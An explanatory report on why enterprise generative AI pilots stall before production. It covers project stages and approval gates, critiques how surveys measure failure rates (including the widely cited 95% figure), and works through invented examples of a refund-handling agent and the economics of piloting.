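# Why promising AI pilots stall before production in enterprises

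## What a pilot is and what production demands

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. Since chatbots made it familiar, companies have tried using it for tasks such as answering customers, summarising contracts and writing software. They usually begin with a small trial. Most firms report that few of these trials lead to daily use, and many of those that stall did what their designers hoped. This is largely because a trial leaves out much of what a company must settle before it can depend on such a system.

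### Language models and agents

Most office uses of AI rely on a language model, a large mathematical function that developers fit to enormous amounts of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. Further training makes its answers more useful. Those answers come from patterns in the training text rather than from rules written for tasks such as handling a complaint or reading a lease, so one model can do many different jobs. For the same reason, it can produce a false statement in fluent prose or give two different answers to the same question.

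The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. A company that buys access to a model still has to supply much of the system around it, including the links to its own records and the rules about who may see them.

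An *agent* is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out several steps, rather than only answering questions. The program around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a search function, a database and a payment form. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit. *Autonomy* is how much the agent may do before a person must step in. A company has a *human in the loop* when a person approves, checks or corrects the output before or soon after it takes effect. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may already have acted on its own mistake. The management scholar Robert Cooper warns in *Why AI Projects Fail* (2026) that one wrong action can set off others before anyone intervenes.

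An imaginary retailer pilots an agent to decide refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the returns policy, and then pays or refuses the refund. The retailer receives 100,000 requests a year. A clerk costs $6 per request and gets 2% of them wrong, either by paying a refund the policy rules out or by refusing one it allows. The agent costs $0.50 per request. These figures are all invented. The clerk's cost and error rate are part of the *baseline*, which is the cost, speed and error rate of the company's current process. The agent's error rate is not yet known, and the retailer is running the pilot partly to measure it.

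### From proof of concept to production

A *proof of concept* is an early test of whether a system can do the job at all. The retailer might run its agent on a few hundred old requests and compare the results with the clerks' decisions, without any customer noticing. A *pilot* is a limited trial with few users, chosen data and no obligation to keep it running. *Production* is regular use in real work, where the data are live, somebody owns the system, somebody monitors it, and its failures have consequences.

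In *SCALE*, Gordon, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce the difference between a proof of concept and production to two questions, "can this work?" for the first and "can we rely on it in a live setting" for the second. Most of them work at the Geological Survey of Queensland, which built a proof of concept called the Digital Librarian. The experiment succeeded, but the Survey then found that turning it into a service staff could operate, govern and trust was a harder and quite different task. It has since decided to move towards a pilot.

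The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian government on digital projects, published guidance in March on moving from proof of concept through pilot to production. Its *AI transition stages and dimensions* gives the example of a tool that summarises long policy documents. In the proof of concept, an agency tries the tool on historical case files. In the pilot, a small group of policy officers in one division uses it on real documents with the sensitive parts blacked out, and reports on its accuracy and ease of use. In production, the whole agency has the tool, which is connected to the secure document stores and supported by IT staff. The Digital Transformation Agency expects some proofs of concept to fail, but wants failures in a pilot to stay under control and failures in production to be rare, with plans for carrying on when they happen.

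Writers define these stages differently. The Australian guidance treats "scale" as another name for production. In stricter usage, *scaling* means extending a system already in production to more users, teams or functions. IGC's *Adapt and scale*, one step of an online playbook for AI projects, also puts scaling after production. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and counted a phased rollout as a pilot. They then analysed pilots and production systems together as "deployed agents". A figure for deployed systems may therefore include some that their owners have not yet committed to keeping.

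A pilot *stalls* when it meets its aims but the company neither moves it into production nor decides to end it. If the retailer closes the project because its agent pays out too many bad refunds, both the pilot and the managers have done their jobs. But if the agent performs well and a year later the same few clerks are still trying it on the same sample, with no decision made, the pilot has stalled. The Digital Transformation Agency calls technically sound projects that end this way "shelfware" and blames weak sponsorship, unclear ownership, inadequate risk controls and unfinished technical work.

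### The gates, and who can stop a project at each

A project passes a series of gates between the first idea and daily use. The term comes from product development. *AI Powered Stage Gate*, from the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), describes a gate as a point where management decides whether to commit more resources, using criteria fixed beforehand and a review by several departments. This lets the company learn from a small investment before deciding whether to spend more.

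Titles and order vary from company to company, and some reviews run side by side, but the usual gates are these:

| Gate | What the project must show | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | The problem is worth solving, and the gain should exceed the full cost | The executive who would fund it |
| Evaluation | The system does the task well enough on realistic cases, including odd ones and messy data | The business owner, meaning the manager responsible for the work |
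| Security and legal review | The system protects data, resists attack and complies with the law | The heads of security, privacy and legal affairs |
| Integration | The system works with the company's live databases and software | The IT department, and the owners of the systems it must connect to |
| Limited release | The system holds up in live work on a small share of users or cases | The business owner, and the managers whose staff rely on it |
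| General release | The company has the money, staff and named owner to run the system for everyone who needs it | Senior management |

A limited release can look much like a pilot from outside, but the company has already accepted a duty to run the system, and someone is accountable for what it does.

Government agencies write some of these powers down. The checklist in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 1* requires an agency to ask, before a proof of concept starts, whether its Accountable Official and Chief AI Officer have approved it. After the proof of concept, the agency checks business sponsorship, privacy and whether enough money is available to reach production. Before the system spreads further, the agency must establish who owns it and who is accountable across teams. A project can fail any of these checks even if it is technically excellent.

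Private firms often have fewer formal steps. *Adopting Artificial Intelligence for New Product Development* (Cooper, 2024) describes a process with four gates, each requiring management's signature. At the first, managers assign people to write a business case. At the second, they approve buying or developing a system. At the third, they send it to a pilot based on a proof of concept, and at the fourth, they release it to production and fund the expansion. Cooper intends the gates to stop weak projects as well as pass good ones, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that a company is doing badly.

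The share of projects that reach production can be low even when reviewers at each gate approve most of the projects they see. For example, if there are six gates, a hypothetical 80% of projects pass each one, and the decisions are independent, only about 26% of projects pass all six.

A halted project usually stalls because questions about it go unanswered. If a security team refuses a project, its owner can fix the fault or give up, but the project stays in limbo if the team has questions that nobody working on it can answer. According to CXOTalk's *The First Wave of Enterprise AI*, an article based on interviews with executives and advisers, companies usually discover weak foundations when a deployment review halts the release, and rarely by looking for them. To catch this earlier, Gordon and colleagues suggest that a project is not ready to leave the proof-of-concept stage if the team's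 answer to most hard questions is that it will work things out in production. They also want every stage to end in an explicit choice to proceed, pause, redesign, scale or stop.

### Why a pilot makes a system look better than it is

Teams arrive at the later gates unprepared partly because the pilot went so smoothly. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), based on a survey of 3,235 directors and executives and 15 interviews, attributes the problem to a mismatch between what a pilot needs and what production needs. A small team can run a pilot for a few months on cleaned data in an isolated environment. Production typically requires infrastructure investment, integration with existing systems, security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring and ongoing maintenance. Deloitte adds that a project estimated at three months can take 18 once integration problems appear. It names no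 project behind those numbers, so they are better read as a consultancy's illustration than as an average. The mechanism is still plausible, because people who base their estimates on a pilot have seen only part of the work.

In a pilot, a small team's unrecorded work can be mistaken for the performance of the software. The people who built the system sit close to it, notice when an answer looks odd, and repair the data by hand. IBM's *Why most enterprise AI projects stall before they scale* describes a global bank whose agent retrieved financial data and drafted regulatory reports faster than any manual process. Managers began to plan a wider rollout, but it never happened. The agent still depended on datasets that a small team curated, people had to validate its output by hand, and the reports needed further reconciliation before the bank could submit them. The case illustrates the problem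 but is weak evidence of how often it happens, because IBM does not name the bank and the article goes on to recommend an IBM data product.

Cleaning the data has a similar effect, since whoever tidies a sample tends to remove the cases that cause errors, such as a duplicate order, a missing date or a message about two purchases. Small samples also miss rare cases. If one request in 2,000 has a feature that the system mishandles, a pilot of 300 requests has an 86% chance of including none of them, while a company with 40,000 requests a year will receive about twenty. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 2* tells agencies to test on edge cases and noisy data before they scale, and to check how the system copes with heavy loads.

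Isolation also makes a pilot easier. A proof of concept often simulates its connections to other software. The retailer's agent might read a copy of the order records and recommend refunds that nobody pays. In production it has to read the live records while other programs are changing them, and it needs permission to move money. Officials at a roundtable summarised by Public Sector Network said that many pilots fail because the pilot environment is too unlike production, and that the ideas are often sound. They argued that if a team ignores security and governance during the pilot, adding them later can become prohibitively expensive.

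A general release reaches reluctant users whom a pilot that asks for volunteers mostly misses. Deloitte reports that 13% of non-technical workers are highly enthusiastic about AI and another 55% are open to exploring it, while 21% would rather not use it but will if they must, and 4% distrust and avoid it. These figures come from a survey of leaders, who may misjudge their staff. Even so, volunteers will come mostly from the first two groups. They forgive mistakes, rephrase questions that get bad answers and tell the developers what went wrong.

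A pilot involves little maintenance because a trial of a few months can end before anything around the system changes. In production, the company's data, its policies, the law and the model all change. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions, surrounding code and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer model can break the workflow. Some teams run the old model alongside the new one for this reason. Switching to a better model therefore adds work, at least for a while, and someone needs the time and budget to do it.

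A company can choose different conditions for its pilot. The Australian guidance calls for a much more realistic pilot than Deloitte describes, with real users, live or nearly live data, and partial connections to existing systems. Of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, six were pilots, and all six served real users. Cooper (2026) advises companies to design for deployment before the pilot begins, and to test integration, security and running costs during it. But a pilot that resembles production needs some of the same reviews and connections, and a company may not want to pay for those before it knows whether the idea has any merit. Running a cheap proof of concept first would address this, provided somebody is willing to fund the realistic pilot afterward.

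Companies often start pilots without planning how to scale them. Deloitte describes companies that can't predict which experiments will pay off, so they keep funding new pilots, which cost little and carry little risk, instead of doing the harder work of expanding the successful ones. A healthcare AI leader told Deloitte's interviewers that people starting pilots often had no answer when asked how they would scale up if the pilot succeeded.

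## How many pilots stall, and what the surveys measure

The best-known estimate of how many pilots stall, 95%, comes from one small study and does not measure what most people who repeat it think it does. Other surveys put the share of abandoned projects anywhere from about a quarter to more than half. The estimates differ mainly because researchers measure different things. They may count projects or companies, and they may ask whether a project was closed, is in daily use, or has raised profits. A failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted, whom they surveyed, and how they defined success.

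### The 95% figure

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI. They wrote for Project NANDA, a group with ties to the MIT Media Lab, and headlines soon presented the result as an MIT finding that 95% of AI pilots fail. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

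Their main evidence is a chart showing the share of organisations that reached each of three stages. It separates general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job. The imaginary retailer's refund agent would be task-specific. The last column below is the share that succeeded divided by the share that ran a pilot.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Success among those that piloted |
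|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Out of 100 organisations, 20 piloted a task-specific tool and 5 succeeded, a conversion rate of 25%. The other 95 include 80 that never ran a pilot, which reflects low adoption rather than failed pilots. For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues give a conversion rate of about 83%, although the figures in their chart work out at 80%.

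The 25% figure counts organisations rather than pilots, so a company that succeeded with one of six pilots would count as a success. It is also valid only if all three percentages describe the same group. Challapally and colleagues do not confirm this, and they note that sample sizes vary by category. If the group is the 52 organisations they interviewed, about ten ran a pilot and about three succeeded. Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

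The report also uses the 5% figure for several quantities that can differ widely. The summary first gives it as the share of "integrated AI pilots" that produce millions in value, then a few lines later as the share of organisations that reached production. Further on, it is the share of custom tools that reach production. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Both rates are higher than 25% and much higher than 5%. However, a table in the same part of the report labels almost identical numbers as shares of all deployments, which would mean they are not success rates.

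The study defines success in two ways. A note under the chart counts a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The definition in the appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and according to the appendix, the team measured returns six months after the pilot. If the retailer's agent went into daily use and saved a little money, it would be in production and might meet the appendix's definition, but it would fail the one under the chart. Neither definition supports the claim of zero return, because a tool could fail either one and still produce a modest gain. The research ended in June 2025, so the team could measure six-month returns only for pilots that had finished by the end of 2024.

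Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% came from. According to Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Werbach called on Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, which reproduces Werbach's post, criticizes the report more specifically for omitting the answers to an interview question about return on investment. The report also omits the answers to two other questions in the interview guide, about how many generative AI pilots executives had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were now deployed at scale. Those answers would have given a conversion rate directly.

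Raynovich, an analyst at the research firm Futuriom, goes further and argues that a 95% failure rate is impossible, because Futuriom has collected more than 130 cases of companies reporting gains from AI. Those cases don't rule out a 95% failure rate, because the collection includes only successes, and Raynovich concedes that it is biased towards them. The criticism that the report doesn't explain its denominators is much stronger.

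Project NANDA also had an interest in the diagnosis, because it develops protocols, the shared technical rules that let agents find one another and work together. Challapally and colleagues conclude that pilots fail mostly because AI tools do not remember or learn, and they recommend agents with memory, connected through protocols that include NANDA's own. That interest is a reason to want to see the data, though it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge a complex system. Their interviews do support the claim that, in early 2025, companies found it much harder to get value from task-specific tools than to give staff a chatbot. Even that comparison is rough, because the definition of success under the chart covers only the task-specific tools.

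### Four other measures

People often quote four other sources alongside the 95% figure: S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, Deloitte's January 2026 survey, and a McKinsey survey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | When, and who answered | What it measures | Result | Sponsor's interest |
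|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues (Project NANDA) | January–June 2025; 52 organisations interviewed and 153 leaders surveyed | Whether organisations had investigated, piloted and successfully implemented task-specific tools | 60%, 20% and 5% | Develops agent protocols that the report recommends |
| S&P Global | October–November 2024; 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe | Share of a company's AI proofs of concept that it abandons before production | Average of 46%; 42% of companies abandon most, up from 17% | Sells technology research and data |
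| Gartner | End of 2025; no sample given | Share of generative AI projects abandoned after proof of concept; no question given | At least 50% | Sells advice on AI projects |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025; 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | Estimated share of a company's AI experiments now in production | 25% of respondents put it at 40% or more; 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months | Sells AI consulting |
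| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | May–June 2026; 1,719 people in 97 countries | How far a company has progressed in its use of AI | 44% are scaling AI, up from 38% a year earlier | Sells AI consulting |

Only S&P Global and Gartner count abandoned projects, and those projects haven't stalled, because someone decided to end them. Deloitte asks what share of experiments has reached production, and the rest include abandoned, stalled and unfinished ones. McKinsey classifies whole companies. None of the five surveys measures how many successful pilots are still waiting for a decision.

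### Counting abandoned projects

S&P Global asked respondents what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept their organisation abandons before production, "to the best of your knowledge". The 46% is an average of these estimates, and it gives a company with two projects the same weight as a company with a hundred. If one firm scraps both of its projects and another scraps 10 of its 100, the average of their rates is 55%, but together they have abandoned only about 12% of their projects. Small firms with few projects could therefore pull the published average far from the share of all projects that are abandoned. The survey also covers every kind of AI, though people usually quote the 46% as a figure for generative AI.

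The rise from 17% to 42% is in the share of companies that abandon more than half of their projects. A threshold like this can exaggerate a change. If many firms went from abandoning 45% of their projects to 55%, all of them would cross the threshold, although each would be abandoning only slightly more. During the same year, the share of organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60%. Abandonments and releases grew together, as they would if companies attempted more projects. S&P Global blames pressure to deliver quickly, which may be right, but its survey cannot separate the effect of haste from that of more attempts.

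The interviews behind these results date from the last quarter of 2024, though companies and commentators often present the results as describing 2025. 451 Research, S&P Global's technology research arm, released *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025) from the same survey in January 2025, and S&P Global published the version cited here that October. Some retellings also mix up the numbers. The software company Anaconda wrote that the average organisation abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept, "up from 17%". The 17% is the earlier share of companies that abandoned most of their projects, so the two figures do not form a trend.

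Gartner's figure is harder to assess. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. It later raised this to at least 50% and presented it as a finding. Gartner mentions an analysis of "hundreds" of implementations, but doesn't describe the sample, give the question asked or define a project. Its explanation for the abandonments (poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear value) repeats the forecast's wording exactly. On the same page, Gartner invites readers to talk to it about avoiding failure. The 50% figure is close to S&P Global's average, but it adds little independent support because Gartner doesn't explain its method.

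For the 2026 edition of its survey, S&P Global changed its approach and asked companies how each AI initiative they had launched in the past 12 months had turned out. Across all industries, organisations had terminated an average of 26% of these initiatives, according to an S&P Global (2026) article on energy companies. In energy and utilities the figure was 34%, including 9% that companies had switched off after deployment. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 37% of initiatives across all industries were live and delivering value.

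The 46% figure comes from a question about proofs of concept of any age, while the 26% figure covers only projects no more than a year old, many of which have not had time to fail. The drop is therefore not evidence that companies have become better at avoiding these failures.

The two 2026 figures leave 37% of initiatives that companies had neither ended nor earned a return on. This is the closest measure of stalling in any of these surveys, but it is only an upper limit because it includes healthy projects that started two months before the survey and systems that only one department uses. Hanselman and Johnston (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases*, describe the result as a "clogged project pipeline", with many initiatives in limited deployment. They also report that companies see most of their projects as delivering value, so a project in that pipeline is not necessarily a bad one.

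### Counting companies

In Deloitte's survey, a quarter of respondents said that at least 40% of their experiments had reached production. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) misreported this as a quarter of pilots. The survey doesn't show what share of experiments reached production at the average company, but it does limit what that share could be. If the top quarter of companies had deployed exactly 40% of their experiments and the rest none, the average would be 10%. If the top quarter had deployed all of theirs and the rest just under 40%, it would be almost 55%. The survey is therefore consistent with the headline's 25%, but also with 50%.

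Deloitte also asked about deployment "to date", which makes a company look worse when it is starting new pilots quickly. For example, a firm might start four pilots in January, eight in April and sixteen in July, with half of each group succeeding and entering production nine months after starting. By October, the firm would have started 28 pilots and have two in production, a rate of 7%, even though its true success rate is 50%. A nine-month delay is realistic, since Challapally and colleagues found that firms with more than $100 million in revenue took at least that long to go from pilot to full implementation, while the fastest mid-sized firms took about 90 days.

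This effect may partly explain why respondents were so optimistic. More than half expected to have at least 40% of their experiments in production within three to six months, a period that ended by March 2026. Some had good reason to expect a batch of older pilots to finish, but others may have made the usual mistake of underestimating the work that remains after a pilot. Deloitte announced a newer edition of the survey on 29 October 2026 in *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning*. Its published highlights, in *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, cover 3,500 leaders and report that 28% of companies have revenue gains from AI, up from 20%. They include no new figure for experiments in production, so they don't show whether the earlier forecast was right.

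McKinsey's survey is the most recent of the five. Tinkoff and colleagues divide companies that use AI into those that are experimenting, piloting or scaling. Between 2025 and 2026, the experimenting group shrank from 32% to 22%, while the piloting group grew from 30% to 34% and the scaling group from 38% to 44%. Companies are moving forward on the whole, but a company that is scaling one successful chatbot would count as scaling even if it had thirty stalled pilots elsewhere. A company that stayed in the piloting group may have finished last year's pilots and begun new ones.

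Large companies made most of the progress with agents. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40%, while among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. This seems to conflict with the claim by Challapally and colleagues that large enterprises scale the smallest share of their pilots. Both findings could be true, because a large company runs more pilots and can scale one agent even if most of its other pilots fail. The surveys are also a year apart, and agents improved a lot in between.

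Survey results also depend on how scaling is defined. Between January and April, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. 22% said their organisation had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach, half of McKinsey's 44% in the same year. A company that has extended one tool throughout its customer service department might tell McKinsey that it is scaling but still not meet Gartner's definition.

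### Who answers

Most of these surveys reach companies already interested in AI. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* states that the leaders in the January survey came from organisations "on the leading edge of AI", and that half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI.

AI appears less common among a broader group of businesses. S&P Global compiles the Purchasing Managers' Index, a regular survey of private-sector firms, and added questions about AI in autumn 2025. De Lima and colleagues report that only 28% of firms worldwide planned to invest in AI in the coming year, up from 23% a year before. Germany had the highest share at 64%, while the United States stood at 28%. Firms with no plans to invest may still use AI, because staff can use free tools or features in existing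 software. Even so, the gap between these figures and the consultancies' is large enough to show that the consultancies' samples do not represent business in general.

Official statistics offer only a limited check. Particle.news' *Agentic AI Advances in the Workplace as Enterprises Reassess Pace and Oversight* reported in 2025 that AI use among large American companies had slipped from a peak of 14% to 12%, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey. The survey measures how many companies use AI, so it cannot show whether failed pilots caused the decline, even though the article mentions the decline together with the 95% figure. The number can fall because companies close pilots, because they stop using a finished product, or because of ordinary variation between survey rounds.

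It is hard to tell whether the consultancies' samples raise or lower the stall rate. Companies at the leading edge have more experience and better data, which should help their pilots, but they may also try more projects and harder ones. Either way, their stall rate is a poor guide for a company making its first attempt.

Respondents' seniority could also affect the results. Most respondents estimate from memory rather than consult a list of projects, and an executive may never hear about a small trial that faded away in a regional office or one that a few clerks are still running. Of the 1,490 people in McKinsey's survey who answered a question about their own use of AI at work, 654 held a top executive post and only 195 were individual contributors, meaning staff who manage nobody. Surveys of leaders may therefore miss pilots that stall quietly, though nobody has published a comparison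 that would show how many.

### What counts as success

The same survey can suggest that AI is succeeding or failing, depending on which question is reported. In McKinsey's 2026 results, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. Just 6% reported that AI had contributed at least 5% of profit and had brought significant value. Someone arguing that AI fails could truthfully report that 94% of companies fall short of McKinsey's highest category, even though most respondents said it had made them more productive.

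The profit figure is the most relevant to a company's owners, and it did not change as more companies began scaling. Tinkoff and colleagues read this as a gap between individual gains and company-wide results. A worker who finishes a report an hour early is more productive, but the company earns more only if someone uses that hour for something valuable or cuts a cost. There are also less discouraging explanations. Profits may follow with a delay, early rollouts cost money, and few companies can separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. The survey records only managers' impressions, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

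The results of S&P Global's 2024 survey depend heavily on whether any positive effect counts or only a strong one. Among companies using generative AI, 76% reported a positive effect on revenue growth and 74% on cost management. But 46% of the same companies had seen no "strong positive impact" on any of the seven objectives the survey asked about.

Deadlines have a similar effect. De Lima and colleagues report that respondents considered 46% of recent initiatives on track to earn back their cost within 12 months. The match with the 46% of proofs of concept abandoned in the earlier survey is a coincidence, and the two numbers measure nearly opposite things. Owners don't consider a project a failure just because it misses a 12-month target. In the energy industry, respondents expected only 43% of projects to pay back in that time, but S&P Global found that the most common answer for every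 objective was that the project had broadly met it.

The most useful test of whether a pilot has stalled is whether the system entered production. Profit is a separate measure, because a system in production can lose money, and a pilot that would have been very profitable can stall. Company accounts don't record the profit lost from such stalled pilots.

### Earlier AI projects and ordinary IT

Companies were abandoning AI projects before generative AI became common. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, repeated estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, about twice the failure rate of IT projects that do not involve AI. RAND took these estimates from others, so the 80% figure, like newer headline figures, doesn't show which projects were counted or how failure was defined.

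In a Gartner survey of 644 people, published in May 2024, respondents said that on average 48% of their AI projects reached production, and that going from prototype to production took eight months. Most companies had little experience with generative AI then, so the 48% figure can serve as a rough historical baseline. By that estimate, about 52% of projects did not reach production, which is close to the 46% that S&P Global found in late 2024 and the 50% that Gartner later published for generative AI.

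On these figures, generative AI projects do not fail much more often than earlier AI projects. The main evidence against this is the jump from 17% to 42% in S&P Global's survey, which asked the same question in two consecutive years. Many companies were trying generative AI for the first time in that period, and the jump is weak evidence about 2026. A reasonable estimate is that companies abandon about half of their AI proofs of concept before production. This estimate relies on managers' recollections, and the number of pilots that succeed and then stall is unknown.

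### When stopping a pilot is the right result

Stopping a pilot can save far more than the pilot cost, so a rate of one half is not necessarily wasteful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten ideas for using AI. Each pilot costs $100,000, and each full rollout costs another $1 million. Two of the ideas would return $5 million each and the other eight nothing, but nobody knows in advance which are which. Suppose also that each pilot correctly shows whether its idea would return anything.

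| What the company does | Cost of pilots | Cost of rollouts | Returns | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots all ten, stops eight and rolls out two | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million | $7 million gain |
| Rolls out all ten without pilots | None | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Pilots all ten and never decides | $1 million | None | None | $1 million loss |

The company that stops eight of its ten pilots does best by far. It would still do better than the company that skipped the pilots even if each pilot cost up to $800,000. Yet it would look bad in the surveys. It would tell S&P Global that it abandons 80% of its projects, placing it among the companies that abandon most of them. It would tell Deloitte that 20% of its experiments are in production, well below the 40% mark. The company that never decides would tell S&P Global that it had abandoned no projects.

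Pilots are most valuable when most ideas are bad. For example, a company might pilot ten ideas at $100,000 each and save $1 million for each bad idea it catches. After paying for the pilots, it would gain $7 million if eight of the ideas were bad, but only $1 million if two were. A high stop rate can therefore mean that a company is testing uncertain ideas cheaply.

The example depends on pilots correctly showing which ideas are good, which is less likely when they use cleaned data and enthusiastic volunteers. Suppose these conditions lead the company to approve three of the bad ideas along with the two good ones. It now spends $5 million on rollouts, and its gain falls from $7 million to $4 million. Its stop rate also falls, from 80% to 50%, so it appears more successful while earning less. Wrongly stopping a good idea costs more than approving a bad one. If the company stops one of the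 two good ideas, it saves $1 million on the rollout but loses $5 million in returns, so its gain falls from $7 million to $3 million.

There is some evidence that companies willing to stop projects do better. Gartner describes high performers that track the returns on their AI initiatives, review them regularly, and reallocate or discontinue the weak ones. These companies reported positive returns on 81% of their initiatives, while low performers did not know the return on 29% of theirs. But closing weak projects can raise the success rate of those that remain even if no individual project improves, and Gartner defines high performers partly by whether they track returns. The comparison is consistent with the argument for stopping early, but it can't show that a struggling company would earn more by copying the practice.

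## Choosing a pilot whose result can be judged

Stopping a weak pilot saves money only if somebody can tell that it is weak, which is often impossible because the company never decided what result would count as success. Even if everyone who took part liked the pilot, managers then have no grounds to pay for production or to close it, so the easiest choice is to extend it.

### When everyone likes the pilot

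Suppose five of the imaginary retailer's clerks test the refund agent for three months. The agent recommends a decision on each request, and the clerk approves or changes it. Afterwards, the clerks say they like the agent and that it saves them about two minutes per request.

User satisfaction is useful to measure because staff avoid tools they hate. But clerks may like a refund agent for reasons that cost the retailer money. For example, an agent that recommended paying almost every refund would spare them many arguments with angry customers.

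An agent that saves two minutes per request can make or lose money. Suppose a request takes a clerk 12 minutes at 50 cents a minute, which gives the $6 baseline. The year's 100,000 requests then take 20,000 hours, or the work of about 12 full-time clerks. Saving two minutes on each would free the time of two clerks, worth $100,000, while the agent's fees would be $50,000. If two clerks move into vacant jobs that the retailer would otherwise have to fill, it gains $50,000 a year. If all 12 stay and handle the same requests as before, it loses $50,000.

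Errors could also reverse the result. If a wrong decision costs $50 on average and the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the extra 1,000 mistakes cancel the gain. The two minutes are only the clerks' impression, which may leave out the time they spent checking the agent's recommendations.

When the managers meet, the head of customer service can point to the time saved, and the finance director can ask where the financial gain is. Both have a fair point, so they extend the trial by three months, which will produce more of the same evidence. Gartner (2026) found that among managers of companies' IT infrastructure, confidence drops and projects stall when expectations are unrealistic and results do not appear quickly.

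### What to settle before the start

The retailer could avoid this argument by agreeing on a few things before the pilot begins:

| What to settle | What the retailer writes down |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend a decision on each refund request, for a clerk to approve or change |
| Baseline | Cost and error rate of requests that the same clerks handle without the agent in the same weeks, expected to be about $6 and 2% |
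| Measure of success | Clerk time plus agent fees per request, with no real rise in errors |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who will pay for production out of next year's budget if the agent passes |
| Result that ends the pilot | A cost of $5 or more per request, or an error rate above 2.5%, after three months |

The retailer set the $5 limit because it expects to spend $100,000 a year, or $1 per request, on maintaining and monitoring the agent in production, so the other costs must fall by more than $1 per request. An agent that saves two minutes lowers them only to $5.50. This result led to an argument in the first version of the pilot, but now the retailer would end the project or send it back for a redesign.

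Choosing a task for a pilot means choosing a problem to solve, but many companies start with the technology. S&P Global (2025) lists a lack of targeted application among the main difficulties of companies that struggle with generative AI, along with skills shortages, user rejection and poor accuracy. The size of the task matters too. Channel Dive quotes a warning that technology chiefs may scope a pilot too narrowly or too broadly, and may need several attempts. If the retailer's agent handled only refund requests for unworn socks, it could pass easily, but the retailer would learn little about how it would handle other refunds. If the agent handled every customer complaint, the result would combine so many kinds of work that nobody could tell which had succeeded.

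A valuable task can still be a poor choice for a pilot if the project cannot pass later checks. S&P Global found that organisations with fewer failed projects were more likely to consider compliance, risk and data availability when selecting projects. This is only a correlation, since careful companies may differ from others in many ways, but checking early whether the order records are accessible takes very little effort.

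The baseline has to come from comparable work. If the retailer measured its clerks in November and the agent in January, it would be comparing ordinary weeks with the rush of returned Christmas presents. It is safer to assign each incoming request at random to one process or the other, and to have an experienced clerk recheck the decisions without knowing which process produced them. Many teams do not compare even their deployed agents with a baseline. Judging the result also requires spending figures, which some companies lack. In its survey on scaling AI, Gartner found that about 11% of organisations did not know what their function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025.

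The pilot also has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. If the agent gets 6 of 300 requests wrong, its measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. With 100 errors in 5,000 requests, the range narrows to 1.6%–2.4%. Five clerks handle about 11,000 requests in three months, so the retailer could give the agent half of them and get a usable estimate. But rechecking thousands of decisions is expensive, so a company may reasonably prefer a task where mistakes are easier to spot.

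Naming the main measure in advance stops people from choosing a flattering one later. Suppose an agent makes no difference, but the team tracks ten independent measures, each with a 10% chance of looking better through luck. There is a 65% chance that at least one will look better, and an enthusiastic sponsor can present it as evidence that the pilot worked. The retailer can still record customer satisfaction and staff morale, as long as it doesn't make one of them the main measure after seeing the results.

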